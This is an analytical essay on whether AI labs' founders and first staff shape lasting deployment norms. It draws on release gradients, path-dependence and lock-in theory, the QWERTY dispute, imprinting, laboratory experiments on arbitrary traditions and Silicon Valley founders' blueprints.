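# How far early developers shape deployment norms at AI labs

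## Who the early developers are and what lasting influence means

An AI lab is a company, or a research group inside a larger company, that builds AI systems and decides how other people may use them. Its early developers are its founders, founding researchers and first staff. They make the lab's first decisions about release, and for most of the field's short history nobody outside the lab has made those decisions for them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that the organisations building generative systems largely decided for themselves how to release them, and that no standards body existed to build consensus on responsible release.

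A deployment norm is a shared expectation about who gets access to a system, in what form, after what tests and for what uses. A company's decision to withhold one model becomes a norm only once its staff, customers and competitors expect the next model to get similar treatment. Founders and first staff are well placed to start such expectations. It is less clear whether they keep any influence over those expectations, because people leave, new owners arrive, competitors release rival systems, and some models end up outside their developers' control.

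### The labs and their founders

Most of the evidence comes from six labs. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as Hassabis recalled in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019). Google bought it in 2014. The Google researchers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng had already started Google's own group, Google Brain, in 2011. Google merged the two in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

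Facebook, now Meta, launched its research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) in late 2013. According to Meta, Mark Zuckerberg went to the field's main conference to recruit for it. Yann LeCun joined that December as founding director, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI began as a non-profit. Its founding statement of 11 December 2015 named Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, seven other founding members, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in March 2023. He announced it that July, as Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. Inquirer's *xAI* reproduced the twelve names on the company's website, including Musk's.

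Founders are the easiest early developers to name, but the first technical staff may matter as much. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that employees hold unusual power at AI labs because so few people can do the work. It cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It also concedes that executives control the budgets and that there may be no employee who could stop a release alone. This is informed opinion, based on the investor's experience and private conversations. The argument also counts against the idea that *early* developers matter in particular. If researchers' power comes from scarcity, a sought-after researcher who joined last month has it too, and the essay credits recent hires with an immediate effect on how a lab tests its models.

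### How developers make and release a model

A large AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, developers run huge numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output misses its target. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad abilities. Post-training then refines the base model. One technique, fine-tuning, trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as X-ray images. Another rewards the answers that people prefer and penalises the rest.

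Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning needs comparatively little data and computing power. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore change how a model behaves without paying to build it again, and can train away the caution its developer put in.

"Architecture" here means the technical design of a system and of the interface through which people use it. Engineers usually use the word only for the design of the network itself, such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most leading models now use. Developers build limits on use into both the system and the interface. For instance, a filter that blocks harmful requests usually sits outside the model.

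With API access, the model stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw the service. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed the broader term "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as access through a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its usage policies, watch for breaches and revoke permission.

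In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can copy, run and modify the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term "fully open" for models whose developers also publish the source code, training data and documentation. Solaiman describes a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or chat window, API access, downloadable, and fully open.

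Both ends of the gradient carry risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, and that withholding the weights of others might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power. Even when weights are published, not everyone can run the model. Small models run on a personal computer, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines would take at least eight top-end chips, which would cost about $200,000, not counting the servers.

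### The parts of a deployment decision

Deploying a model involves several decisions, and some may last longer than others. The form of release matters most because it determines how many of them the developer can revisit.

| Part of the decision | With API access | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The developer can approve, refuse or charge each user | Anyone with a copy and adequate hardware can run the model |
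| In what form | The developer can add functions, such as fine-tuning, or restrict them | Each holder decides how to run or alter the model |
| After what tests | The developer can test before launch and correct faults later | The developer can test before publication, but cannot correct copies already taken |
| For what uses | The developer can monitor requests and block some of them | A licence can forbid uses, but the developer cannot see most of them |
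| With what power to withdraw | The developer can cut off a user or shut the model down | The developer can stop distributing the model, but copies remain |

The tests a model needs depend partly on how the lab plans to release it. A lab that plans to offer a model through an API can test it with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment must cover what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning. Several labs now set out their required tests in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards.

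If founders publish a model's weights, their successors can't reverse that decision, though they can choose differently for the next model. If the founders offer only an API, their successors can still publish the weights later. The developer doesn't always get to make this choice. The British company Stability AI at first gave people only hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days later. Control through an API is also incomplete, because approved users can share their passwords with people the developer never approved.

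All of this concerns release to outsiders. Labs also use systems internally, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know especially little about that use. Outsiders may therefore have little evidence of whether a lab has firm norms for internal use or none at all.

### Three meanings of lasting influence

The claim that a lab's founders still shape how it deploys its models could mean that a choice they made persists, that they still have a say in new choices, or that the purpose behind their original choice is still served. People easily confuse these meanings, and a hypothetical lab helps to distinguish them.

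Two founders, Ines and Paul, build a model that writes convincing letters. They worry about swindlers, so they offer it only through an API and have an employee vet every applicant. Six years later a larger company buys the lab, and Ines leaves. The new owner keeps the API because customers pay for each request and competitors cannot copy the model. But it drops the vetting and swindlers sign up in large numbers, so the founders' decision to use an API has lasted without serving its original purpose.

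Paul has stayed on and chairs the committee that approves releases. Over the years he has come to think that a few companies controlling such models is a worse danger than fraud, and he persuades the committee to publish the weights of the next model. A founder still has influence, but he has used it to end the founders' own practice. Before publication, a new head of safety who never met Ines has her team remove every example of a fraudulent letter from the training data, and then has the model retrained. The published model is poor at fraud, and the swindlers lose interest. Ines's purpose is served, although she has no influence at the lab and the API-only rule is gone.

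Real labs produce similar mixtures. Brockman co-wrote the 2015 statement describing OpenAI as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the time of Tech Brew's interview with him, *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), he was chairman and chief technology officer of an organisation with a capped-profit arm (one that limits what investors can earn), a partnership with Microsoft and an API for its language model GPT-3. He had kept a senior position while the plan changed. It is harder to say whether the purpose survived. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI added the capped-profit arm to pay for its mission, which would mean that the purpose stayed the same and only the method changed. A critic could answer that the founders had said they would avoid exactly this need for revenue.

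Early developers can keep more or less of a say in a lab's decisions. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists him as director of FAIR until 2017 and as Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, before he moved to his own company, AMI Labs. He spent twelve years at one firm, but his job titles do not show how many release decisions he made or changed. Suleyman's departure from DeepMind in 2019 was only partial, because he took a post at Google, its owner.

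Each of the three meanings of lasting influence requires different evidence. A lab's current release terms are enough to show whether a choice persists. Showing whether a founder still has a say requires knowing who attends the meetings and whether their objections ever change a release. It is hardest to show whether the founders' purpose survives, because that requires knowing both what they wanted and what effects the policy now has.

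### Problems of inference

Lasting norms are easier to find than abandoned ones because people still follow them and companies celebrate them. On FAIR's tenth anniversary, Meta described open science as part of the group's "DNA". In the same article, it acknowledged that research contributions which stand the test of time are easy to identify in retrospect, while hundreds of ideas fail for every breakthrough. The same holds for norms. A fair count would start with every practice a lab had in its first year and check how many remain, but hardly any lab has left such a list, and unwritten habits that a team dropped early usually left no record. OpenAI's founders did write down one early expectation, that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their papers and code, so outsiders can compare it with later practice.

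Written records can mislead too. The founding statement on OpenAI's website now expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the launch, has "as is possible safely" instead, which makes safety a condition of wide distribution. The two texts do not show who changed the wording, when or why, but anyone who judges today's OpenAI against its founders' purpose will get a different answer depending on which copy they use.

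A larger difficulty is that later people might have made the same choice anyway. Strong technological determinism holds that technology follows its own logic and society adapts, so founders hardly matter because any group would have ended up in the same place. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects that view and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that an invention opens a door, but people still decide whether to walk through it. Early developers can therefore matter, but their influence is hard to measure because people choose once when they invent and again when they adopt. If a lab still uses an API ten years later, its current managers may have inherited the practice, or they may have looked at the costs and chosen it again.

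Jedlička grants that determinism is useful for drawing attention to hard constraints, such as the price of hardware. When a model needs $200,000 worth of chips, many customers will prefer to use it on somebody else's servers, whatever the founders believed about safety. Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but early influence may not explain this trend either. Other labs may have copied OpenAI, or they may have reacted separately to models that were becoming more powerful and valuable. Theories of path dependence (early events change the odds of later ones) and imprinting (founding conditions leave a lasting mark on an organisation) give reasons to expect labs to inherit early practices, but the fact that a practice lasted is not by itself evidence for either theory.

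Comparing labs is of limited help because they are not independent of one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Sutskever worked at Google Brain before co-founding OpenAI. Musk co-chaired OpenAI and later founded xAI, whose first team had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Research, among other places. If two of these labs share a norm, the same people may have carried it from one to the other, so a comparison of six labs includes rather fewer than six independent cases.

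Some founders stay and change their minds, as Paul did. His vote to publish the weights is good evidence that he has power now, but no evidence that the lab's early choice influenced its later ones. The lab may instead have changed him, through years of commercial pressure. Asking him will not settle this, since people tend to remember their old aims as closer to their present ones than they were. His writing from before the change is a better guide to what he wanted at the start.

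## Theories of why early choices persist

An early choice can outlast the people who made it if their successors find it too expensive to change. Economists use the term "lock-in" for the extreme form of path dependence, in which switching to an alternative costs more than any one actor will pay. Political scientists and sociologists describe similar persistence in governments and firms, but they attribute it to other causes and so expect different events to end it.

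### Arthur's model of adoption

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who circulated a first version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, A and B, and each person is equally likely to prefer either one. Each option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit when others use the same option.

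Suppose software companies can either rent an AI model through an API or run a downloaded one. Some rent because they would rather not look after servers, and others run a downloaded model because they want to keep their data in-house. Each company adds a little to the stock of tutorials, compatible tools and engineers who know how to work with the option it chooses.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, sets out the model with simple numbers. An adopter's favourite is worth 10 at the start and the other option 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. A company that prefers B will therefore choose A anyway once

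8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B),

which happens when A's lead exceeds 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. In general, the lock-in threshold is the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. Past that point everyone chooses A, whatever they would have liked at the start, and every choice makes the lead larger. The same threshold applies to B in the other direction.

Leads are whole numbers, so a lead of 21 settles the matter. Until then each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one with equal odds, provided that a company facing an exact tie follows its own preference. The lead is a random walk between barriers at +21 and −21. Let p(x) be the chance that A wins when it leads by x. After the next arrival the lead will be x + 1 or x − 1, so p(x) must be the average of p(x + 1) and p(x − 1). Only a straight line has that property. It rises from 0 at −21 to 1 at +21, which gives

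p(x) = (x + 21) ÷ 42.

A wins half the time from a level start and 31 times in 42, or about 74%, with a head start of 10. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the result for any pair of thresholds, although its formula for equal odds gives the other option's chance of winning. The paper's model also breaks ties at random, which changes the odds slightly.

A head start matters more when adopters gain more from each other. If each adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 10, and the same lead of 10 would win 21 times in 22. A head start matters much less when later adopters tend to prefer the other option. The right-hand column below uses the same source's formula for unequal odds.

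| A's early lead | A's chance if adopters split evenly | A's chance if 55% of adopters prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% |
| 15 | 86% | 30% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% |

So in this model, early developers have a large influence only if later adopters are almost evenly divided or the lead is already close to the threshold. "Early" also includes hundreds of adopters, most of whom the inventor will never have met, because lock-in takes 441 adopters on average when neither option starts ahead and the odds are even.

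Arthur found that lock-in need not happen if the gains from further adoption level off. Both options can then survive, each with the people who prefer it. Before lock-in, a small subsidy can tip the outcome, but afterwards only a large one will, and it may drive out the option that was winning. He also thought that the most common real case was less random than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. This seems the more likely explanation for an AI lab, whose founders usually have reasons for their first release policy.

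Adopters in the model cannot wait, and they consider only past choices, although Arthur noted that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. A more serious limitation for AI is that nobody in the model owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices or advertise as AI labs do.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and in 1873 mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout. QWERTY had no commanding lead when the 1880s began, with only about 5,000 machines in the United States, according to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Rival makers soon had mechanisms that avoided the jamming, and some used a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose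 main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation centers on typists. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its first teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. A typist's skill is useful only on a matching machine, so offices had reason to buy QWERTY machines as long as most trained typists knew QWERTY, and learners had reason to learn it as long as most offices used it. Retraining was expensive for typists, and employers had little reason to pay for it because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. Changing keyboards was becoming cheaper for manufacturers, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

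David went further and called QWERTY the "wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout, repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious and that better studies found an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most, which would never repay the cost of retraining. *Typing Errors*, published in *Reason* magazine in 1996, brought the argument to a wider audience. It also attacked the theory that David's story had come to support, that the first product to attract customers tends to keep an insurmountable advantage over better ones.

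The dispute over typing speeds is part of a more general argument that bears directly on labs. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters have the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A, although after 90 adoptions B would have been worth 31 to the next person and A is worth only 19. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that an owner of B could profit from this by selling it below cost to roughly the first 20 customers, after which it would attract people unaided, and then raising the price. An inferior standard should therefore last only where nobody could foresee the better one or where switching would cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis used the term "third-degree" path dependence for an inferior outcome that people could profitably have avoided or corrected, and said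 that nobody had documented a case.

Liebowitz and Margolis appear to be right that no profitable switch to another keyboard has been missed. But, as Puffert points out, they never addressed David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY may well owe its position to the order in which things happened, even if the resulting loss is small (Puffert cites an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman). Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, doubts that QWERTY won by accident, and finds that it and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to local needs.

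Britain's coal wagons support David's side better than his own keyboard example does. The wagons were small, antiquated and in poor repair, yet they stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Scott's calculation that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation, and the savings would arrive only after most of the old stock had gone. The state nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and replacement followed quickly. It is unclear whether this case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules. It does show how consolidation can end a lock-in, since a single owner pays the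 whole cost of switching and collects the whole gain.

### Keeping a choice and keeping control of it

An early choice can last even when there was little purpose behind it, so these stories don't necessarily show that founders are powerful. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the gauge he knew from a mining tramway near Newcastle. Two centuries later, more than half of the world's railway routes use that gauge. His rivals for the contract had proposed rails about nine and a half inches further apart. According to Puffert, Stephenson had simply carried on his earlier practice without working out which gauge would be best for the new railways.

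Language Log's *QWERTY forever* recounts that Sholes sold his designs to Remington early on but kept devising layouts he considered more efficient. He applied for a patent on one of them in 1889, a year before he died. David dates the market's lock-in to the mid-1890s, so Sholes lost control of the keyboard through the sale, well before typists' habits made it hard for anyone to change.

Lock-in can prevent a founder from reversing an early choice even if he keeps control of the company. In Arthur's model, an inventor who first preferred A but later came to prefer B could choose again. If A already led by more than 20 adopters, she would still choose A, because its lead would make it worth more than B even to her. Writers on path dependence often blur the point that lock-in preserves a choice while taking away the power of the person who made it to revise it. The stronger the lock-in, the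 less it matters whether that person is still at the company.

A norm at an AI lab can last because it is hard for anyone to change or because a founder insists on it. If customers have built their products around an API, a founder who decides that the API was a mistake faces the same angry customers and lost revenue as any successor would. If the norm lasts because the founder insists on it, she can change it at any time, and it may not survive her departure. Evidence that a founder could overturn a policy at will therefore suggests that the policy is not locked in.

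### Institutions and organisations

Economists developed these ideas for products, but deployment norms also consist partly of rules and committees. The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the theory to such institutions in "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000). Institutions take money and effort to set up, people invest in learning to work within them, and each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. These features all have counterparts in Arthur's model. Pierson added the role of power, since a group that wins an early contest can use its position to rewrite the rules in its favour, which makes the next contest easier to win. He also thought that politics corrects mistakes less well than markets do, because performance is hard to measure, politicians have short horizons, and the designers of institutions often deliberately make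 them hard to change.

Pierson argues that an early choice weakens when something erodes or overwhelms the process that reproduces it. At a lab, the people who gain from a release committee might lose their seats, or a rival's success might make the committee's caution too expensive. Pierson's argument also implies that rules don't necessarily protect founders' intentions, because whoever gains control of the committee can use the same advantages to entrench a different policy.

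The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". Leach (2026) quotes Winner in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* to explain why she studied the US Senate's early hearings on AI. Winner's claim implies that an early choice has less influence as equipment wears out, investors write off their money and habits change.

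The histories above complicate both halves of Winner's claim. None of the gauge-specific equipment from the early railways is still in use, yet the gauge remains, because each new wagon has to fit the existing track and each new stretch of track has to fit the existing wagons. Replacing equipment would make the gauge easier to change only if everything were replaced at once. The typewriter keyboard was still open to change in the 1880s, years after Remington began selling it, but not after typists had acquired skills they could not easily replace. The number of outsiders who have adapted to an AI lab's release policy may therefore be a better guide to the policy's permanence than its age.

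In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard for developers to make important decisions early, even if they have the most latitude then. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, early developers have the most power when they know the least, and their lasting choices may well be mistakes.

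Collingridge advised people to favour decisions they could easily correct, keep alternatives available and look actively for errors, as he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, an early choice is better the faster people can discover a fault in it and the more easily they can act on what they find. API access does fairly well on both counts, while an open-weight release does badly. Founders who follow this advice make their own decisions easy for others to undo, which conflicts with any wish to leave a permanent mark.

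An early practice might last even if no outsider depends on it. Customers can become attached to an API, but they gain little from the details of a lab's internal review before launch, and a new head of research could abolish that review without asking them. In "Social Structure and Organizations" (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that industries founded in different periods still organised work differently long after the conditions of their founding had passed. Later researchers called this imprinting, and it might explain why a lab keeps such a review.

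Stinchcombe gave several explanations for why organisations keep their early forms, and each implies a way for the imprint to fade. An old form may still be the most efficient for its purpose, in which case a change in the work would undermine it. Tradition, vested interests and an ideology that justifies the form may protect it, and these would weaken if the people who held them left faster than they could train replacements. Or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive despite being inefficient, which a strong new rival would change. AI labs now have many rivals and often lose senior people, so on Stinchcombe's reasoning their founding practices should be fairly fragile, unless the practices also help them compete. Researchers have studied start-ups to test how much of a founder's imprint survives when people leave.

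### "Foundational imprints" in AI models

Jedlička extends the idea of imprinting from organisations to AI models. He uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in how later models behave and how developers deploy them. These choices include the text developers train a model on, the constraints they add in post-training, and the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Developers may pass the effects on to successor systems. He suggests that company or government policy can become part of a model's behaviour through these choices.

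Jedlička gives several suggestive examples. Reports and public testing indicate that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, in keeping with Chinese content rules. Musk and xAI have described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and Jedlička thinks this stance may influence how the company moderates it in future. He also contrasts the open-weight releases of Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with models that other companies offer only through an API, and argues that the two approaches are already producing different governance systems and adoption patterns.

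Jedlička argues for his framework without testing any models or following any lab over time, and he says it is not a complete predictive model. His examples also fit other explanations. Chinese developers must obey current law whatever their founders decided, so their models' refusals may reflect that law rather than an imprint. Musk still owns xAI, so Grok reflects its owner's current preferences. To find an imprint, a researcher would need to identify a choice whose original reason no longer applied, then check whether the lab's later models still showed the effects of that choice after the lab had been free to remove them.

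These imprints may be weaker than the railway kind, because a railway that changes its gauge alone loses its connections to its neighbours. A lab that wants its next model to refuse fewer requests can change the training data or the post-training without any other lab's agreement. Customers may complain if their products stop working, and staff may reuse old data because collecting more is expensive. Both make switching harder, but the lab can often handle them by itself.

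## Experiments and start-up data on groups that lose their first members

The ideal test of whether a norm can outlast the people who started it would be to establish the norm in a group, replace the founders one at a time and watch what the newcomers do. Psychologists have run this experiment in laboratories since the 1960s. Nobody can run it on companies, but sociologists have asked start-ups' founders and their successors how they meant to run the firm, and economists have followed start-ups whose founders or first employees died young.

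### Laboratory groups with changing members

Most of the laboratory studies use an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because the light never moves, no estimate of the distance is correct. People who call out their estimates in the same room soon settle on a shared range.

In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition* (1961), Jacobs and Campbell had confederates claim to see the light move 15 to 16 inches, while people with no confederates in their group averaged about 4. After each round, they replaced one member with a newcomer, until no confederates remained. In the version with the most confederates, they made up three of the first four members, according to MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness of prescribed norms* (1976). Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the norm might last indefinitely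 in this version. It decayed sharply towards the natural estimate, as it did in every other version, and the number of confederates made little clear difference.

Part of their explanation was that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they had learnt from. These small differences add up, so a norm can die out without anyone deciding to drop it. If each newcomer closed only a tenth of the gap between the older members' estimate and the natural one, and then taught the next newcomer, less than half of the gap would remain after seven handovers (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

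Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, used a game instead. Three men each chose a number from 0 to 10 without communicating, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. Players could use at least 25 procedures, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy one or a complicated one. They replaced one player at a time for eleven generations and told each newcomer his group's procedure. As MacNeil and Sherif recount, the groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, when none of the original players was left. The groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

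The easy procedures lasted because nobody gains by switching alone, much as with Stephenson's railway gauge. The difficult procedures are a worse sign for founders who hope a demanding safety practice will continue after they leave, because the groups abandoned the official rule even though the experimenters told it to every newcomer.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's norm had failed because it was so implausible. It was almost four times the natural estimate and allowed hardly any variation, whereas people's estimates normally spread over about seven inches. To test this, they ran groups of four under three conditions. One had no confederates. In the other two, three confederates gave estimates spread over seven inches and centred on either 12 or 18 inches. The confederates left one at a time over three generations, and the groups then continued for eight generations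 without them. The table gives each group's average estimate and, in brackets, the share of the newest member's estimates that fell within the planted range.

| Generation without confederates | No planted norm | 12-inch norm | 18-inch norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 inches | 11.2 inches (93%) | 15.9 inches (55%) |
| 2 | 5.2 inches | 10.6 inches (82%) | 13.1 inches (23%) |
| 4 | 4.1 inches | 9.9 inches (70%) | 8.2 inches (5%) |
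| 6 | 5.0 inches | 8.2 inches (29%) | 7.0 inches (0%) |
| 8 | 4.6 inches | 7.3 inches (25%) | 6.5 inches (0%) |

If the longest-serving member left each time, then by the fourth of these generations no one in the group had ever heard a confederate's judgments. Yet the groups with the 12-inch norm still averaged 9.9 inches, more than twice the natural figure. The 18-inch norm had mostly collapsed by then, and from that point on it had a smaller effect in this experiment than the 12-inch norm, even though the confederates had started it six inches higher.

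Each condition had only two groups of teenage boys, who did not know each other and had nothing at stake. The light was also twice as far away as in Jacobs and Campbell's room, so the wider range may not be the only reason even the 18-inch norm took hold at first. MacNeil and Sherif thought people cling much longer to norms about matters they care about, such as politics and religion.

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from the one the group would form under present conditions, a definition that is useful outside the laboratory. An unchanged rule can become arbitrary when conditions change. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to the first conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still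 used it. MacNeil and Sherif attribute this to the huge influx of non-professional soldiers, the better chances of becoming an officer, and the lack of any similar custom in civilian life. English spelling is highly arbitrary by the same definition, yet it has survived for centuries.

For an AI lab, the "natural" norm would be whatever its current staff would choose if they had no tradition to follow. Suppose a lab's founders insisted on six months of testing before each release, and competitors now release a model every few weeks. The rule has become more arbitrary in MacNeil and Sherif's sense, so their results suggest that it will fade faster. An arbitrary norm may still be wise, for example if the models are as dangerous as ever.

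Formal positions may slow the decay. In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), Lynne Zucker used the same illusion but led some participants to believe that the person judging alongside them was just another participant, and others that he or she was the "Light Operator" in an organisation. Participants who learnt from an office-holder passed the estimates on more faithfully, kept to them better over time and gave way less when someone later tried to change them. A lab might preserve its release practices better by giving somebody an official role in approving releases than by relying on respect for a founder. But nobody in Zucker's experiment had any reason to compete for the post or misuse it.

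Newcomers can also overturn a norm deliberately. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) had online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on names for pictures of faces, and paid players when they gave the same name as their partner. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began insisting on a different one. They failed when they were clearly less than a quarter of the group, and succeeded once they reached about a quarter.

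A lab that doubles its staff in a year can easily reach that proportion. Newcomers make up half of its employees, so if half of them share a habit from a previous employer, that group is a quarter of the staff. The threshold probably does not apply to release decisions, though, because players of the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match. At a lab, a handful of executives can decide on a release without most of the staff agreeing, and some who disagree may care a great deal.

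### Founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied persistence in real firms. In the mid-1990s, its researchers began visiting young technology companies in Silicon Valley with at least ten employees, typically about six years old. In the project's first results, *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) found that founders' ideas about employment predicted which personnel policies their firms later adopted and how soon they appointed a full-time personnel manager.

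The researchers asked each founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two of the researchers then independently coded the answers for what would keep employees at the firm, what the firm should look for in recruits, and how it should control employees' work. These three dimensions allowed 36 combinations, but most firms fell close to one of five. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes them as follows.

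| Blueprint | What keeps employees | What the firm looks for in recruits | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
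| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

When an answer was ambiguous, the coders used a default. The three defaults together make up the engineering blueprint, which may therefore look more common than it was.

These categories concern employment, not the release of products, but the two can overlap at a research lab. The star blueprint borrows from academic science, where people expect to publish their work. When OpenAI's founders encouraged researchers to publish papers and code, they were describing both a release policy and a working life. Staff who joined on those terms might see a later decision to withhold models as a change in their job.

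*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) found that nearly half of the 156 firms it examined had departed from the founder's blueprint on at least one of the three dimensions by the time of the interviews. Firms that a founder still led also changed their blueprints, but less often. In the smaller sample that Baron and colleagues used, 57% of these firms had kept the whole blueprint, compared with 23% of firms with another chief executive.

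The figures depend on founders' memories, but Baron and colleagues offer some evidence that those memories were reliable. The blueprint a founder recalled predicted how many managers and administrators the firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If founders had been describing the firm as it was when they were interviewed, the chief executives' blueprints should have predicted those numbers at least as well.

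Changing a blueprint went with a substantial loss of staff. Baron and colleagues' simplest model, based on 93 firms between 1991 and 1995, is

√(annual turnover in per cent) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed).

A firm that kept its whole blueprint would lose about 6.7% of its staff each year (2.594 squared), and a firm that changed all three dimensions would lose about 20.9% (4.574 squared), a difference of about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues give the difference as 3.9 points because they squared the added 1.98 instead of squaring each total and then subtracting. They still found an association between changing the blueprint and higher turnover after controlling for the firm's age, size, industry and funding.

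Firms also had higher turnover when they changed their chief executive, but this link became weak and statistically insignificant once Baron and colleagues controlled for changes in the blueprint. Employees seem to have minded changes in how the firm was run more than the arrival of a new chief executive. If that applies to AI labs, a successor who keeps the founders' practices may also keep most of the founders' staff.

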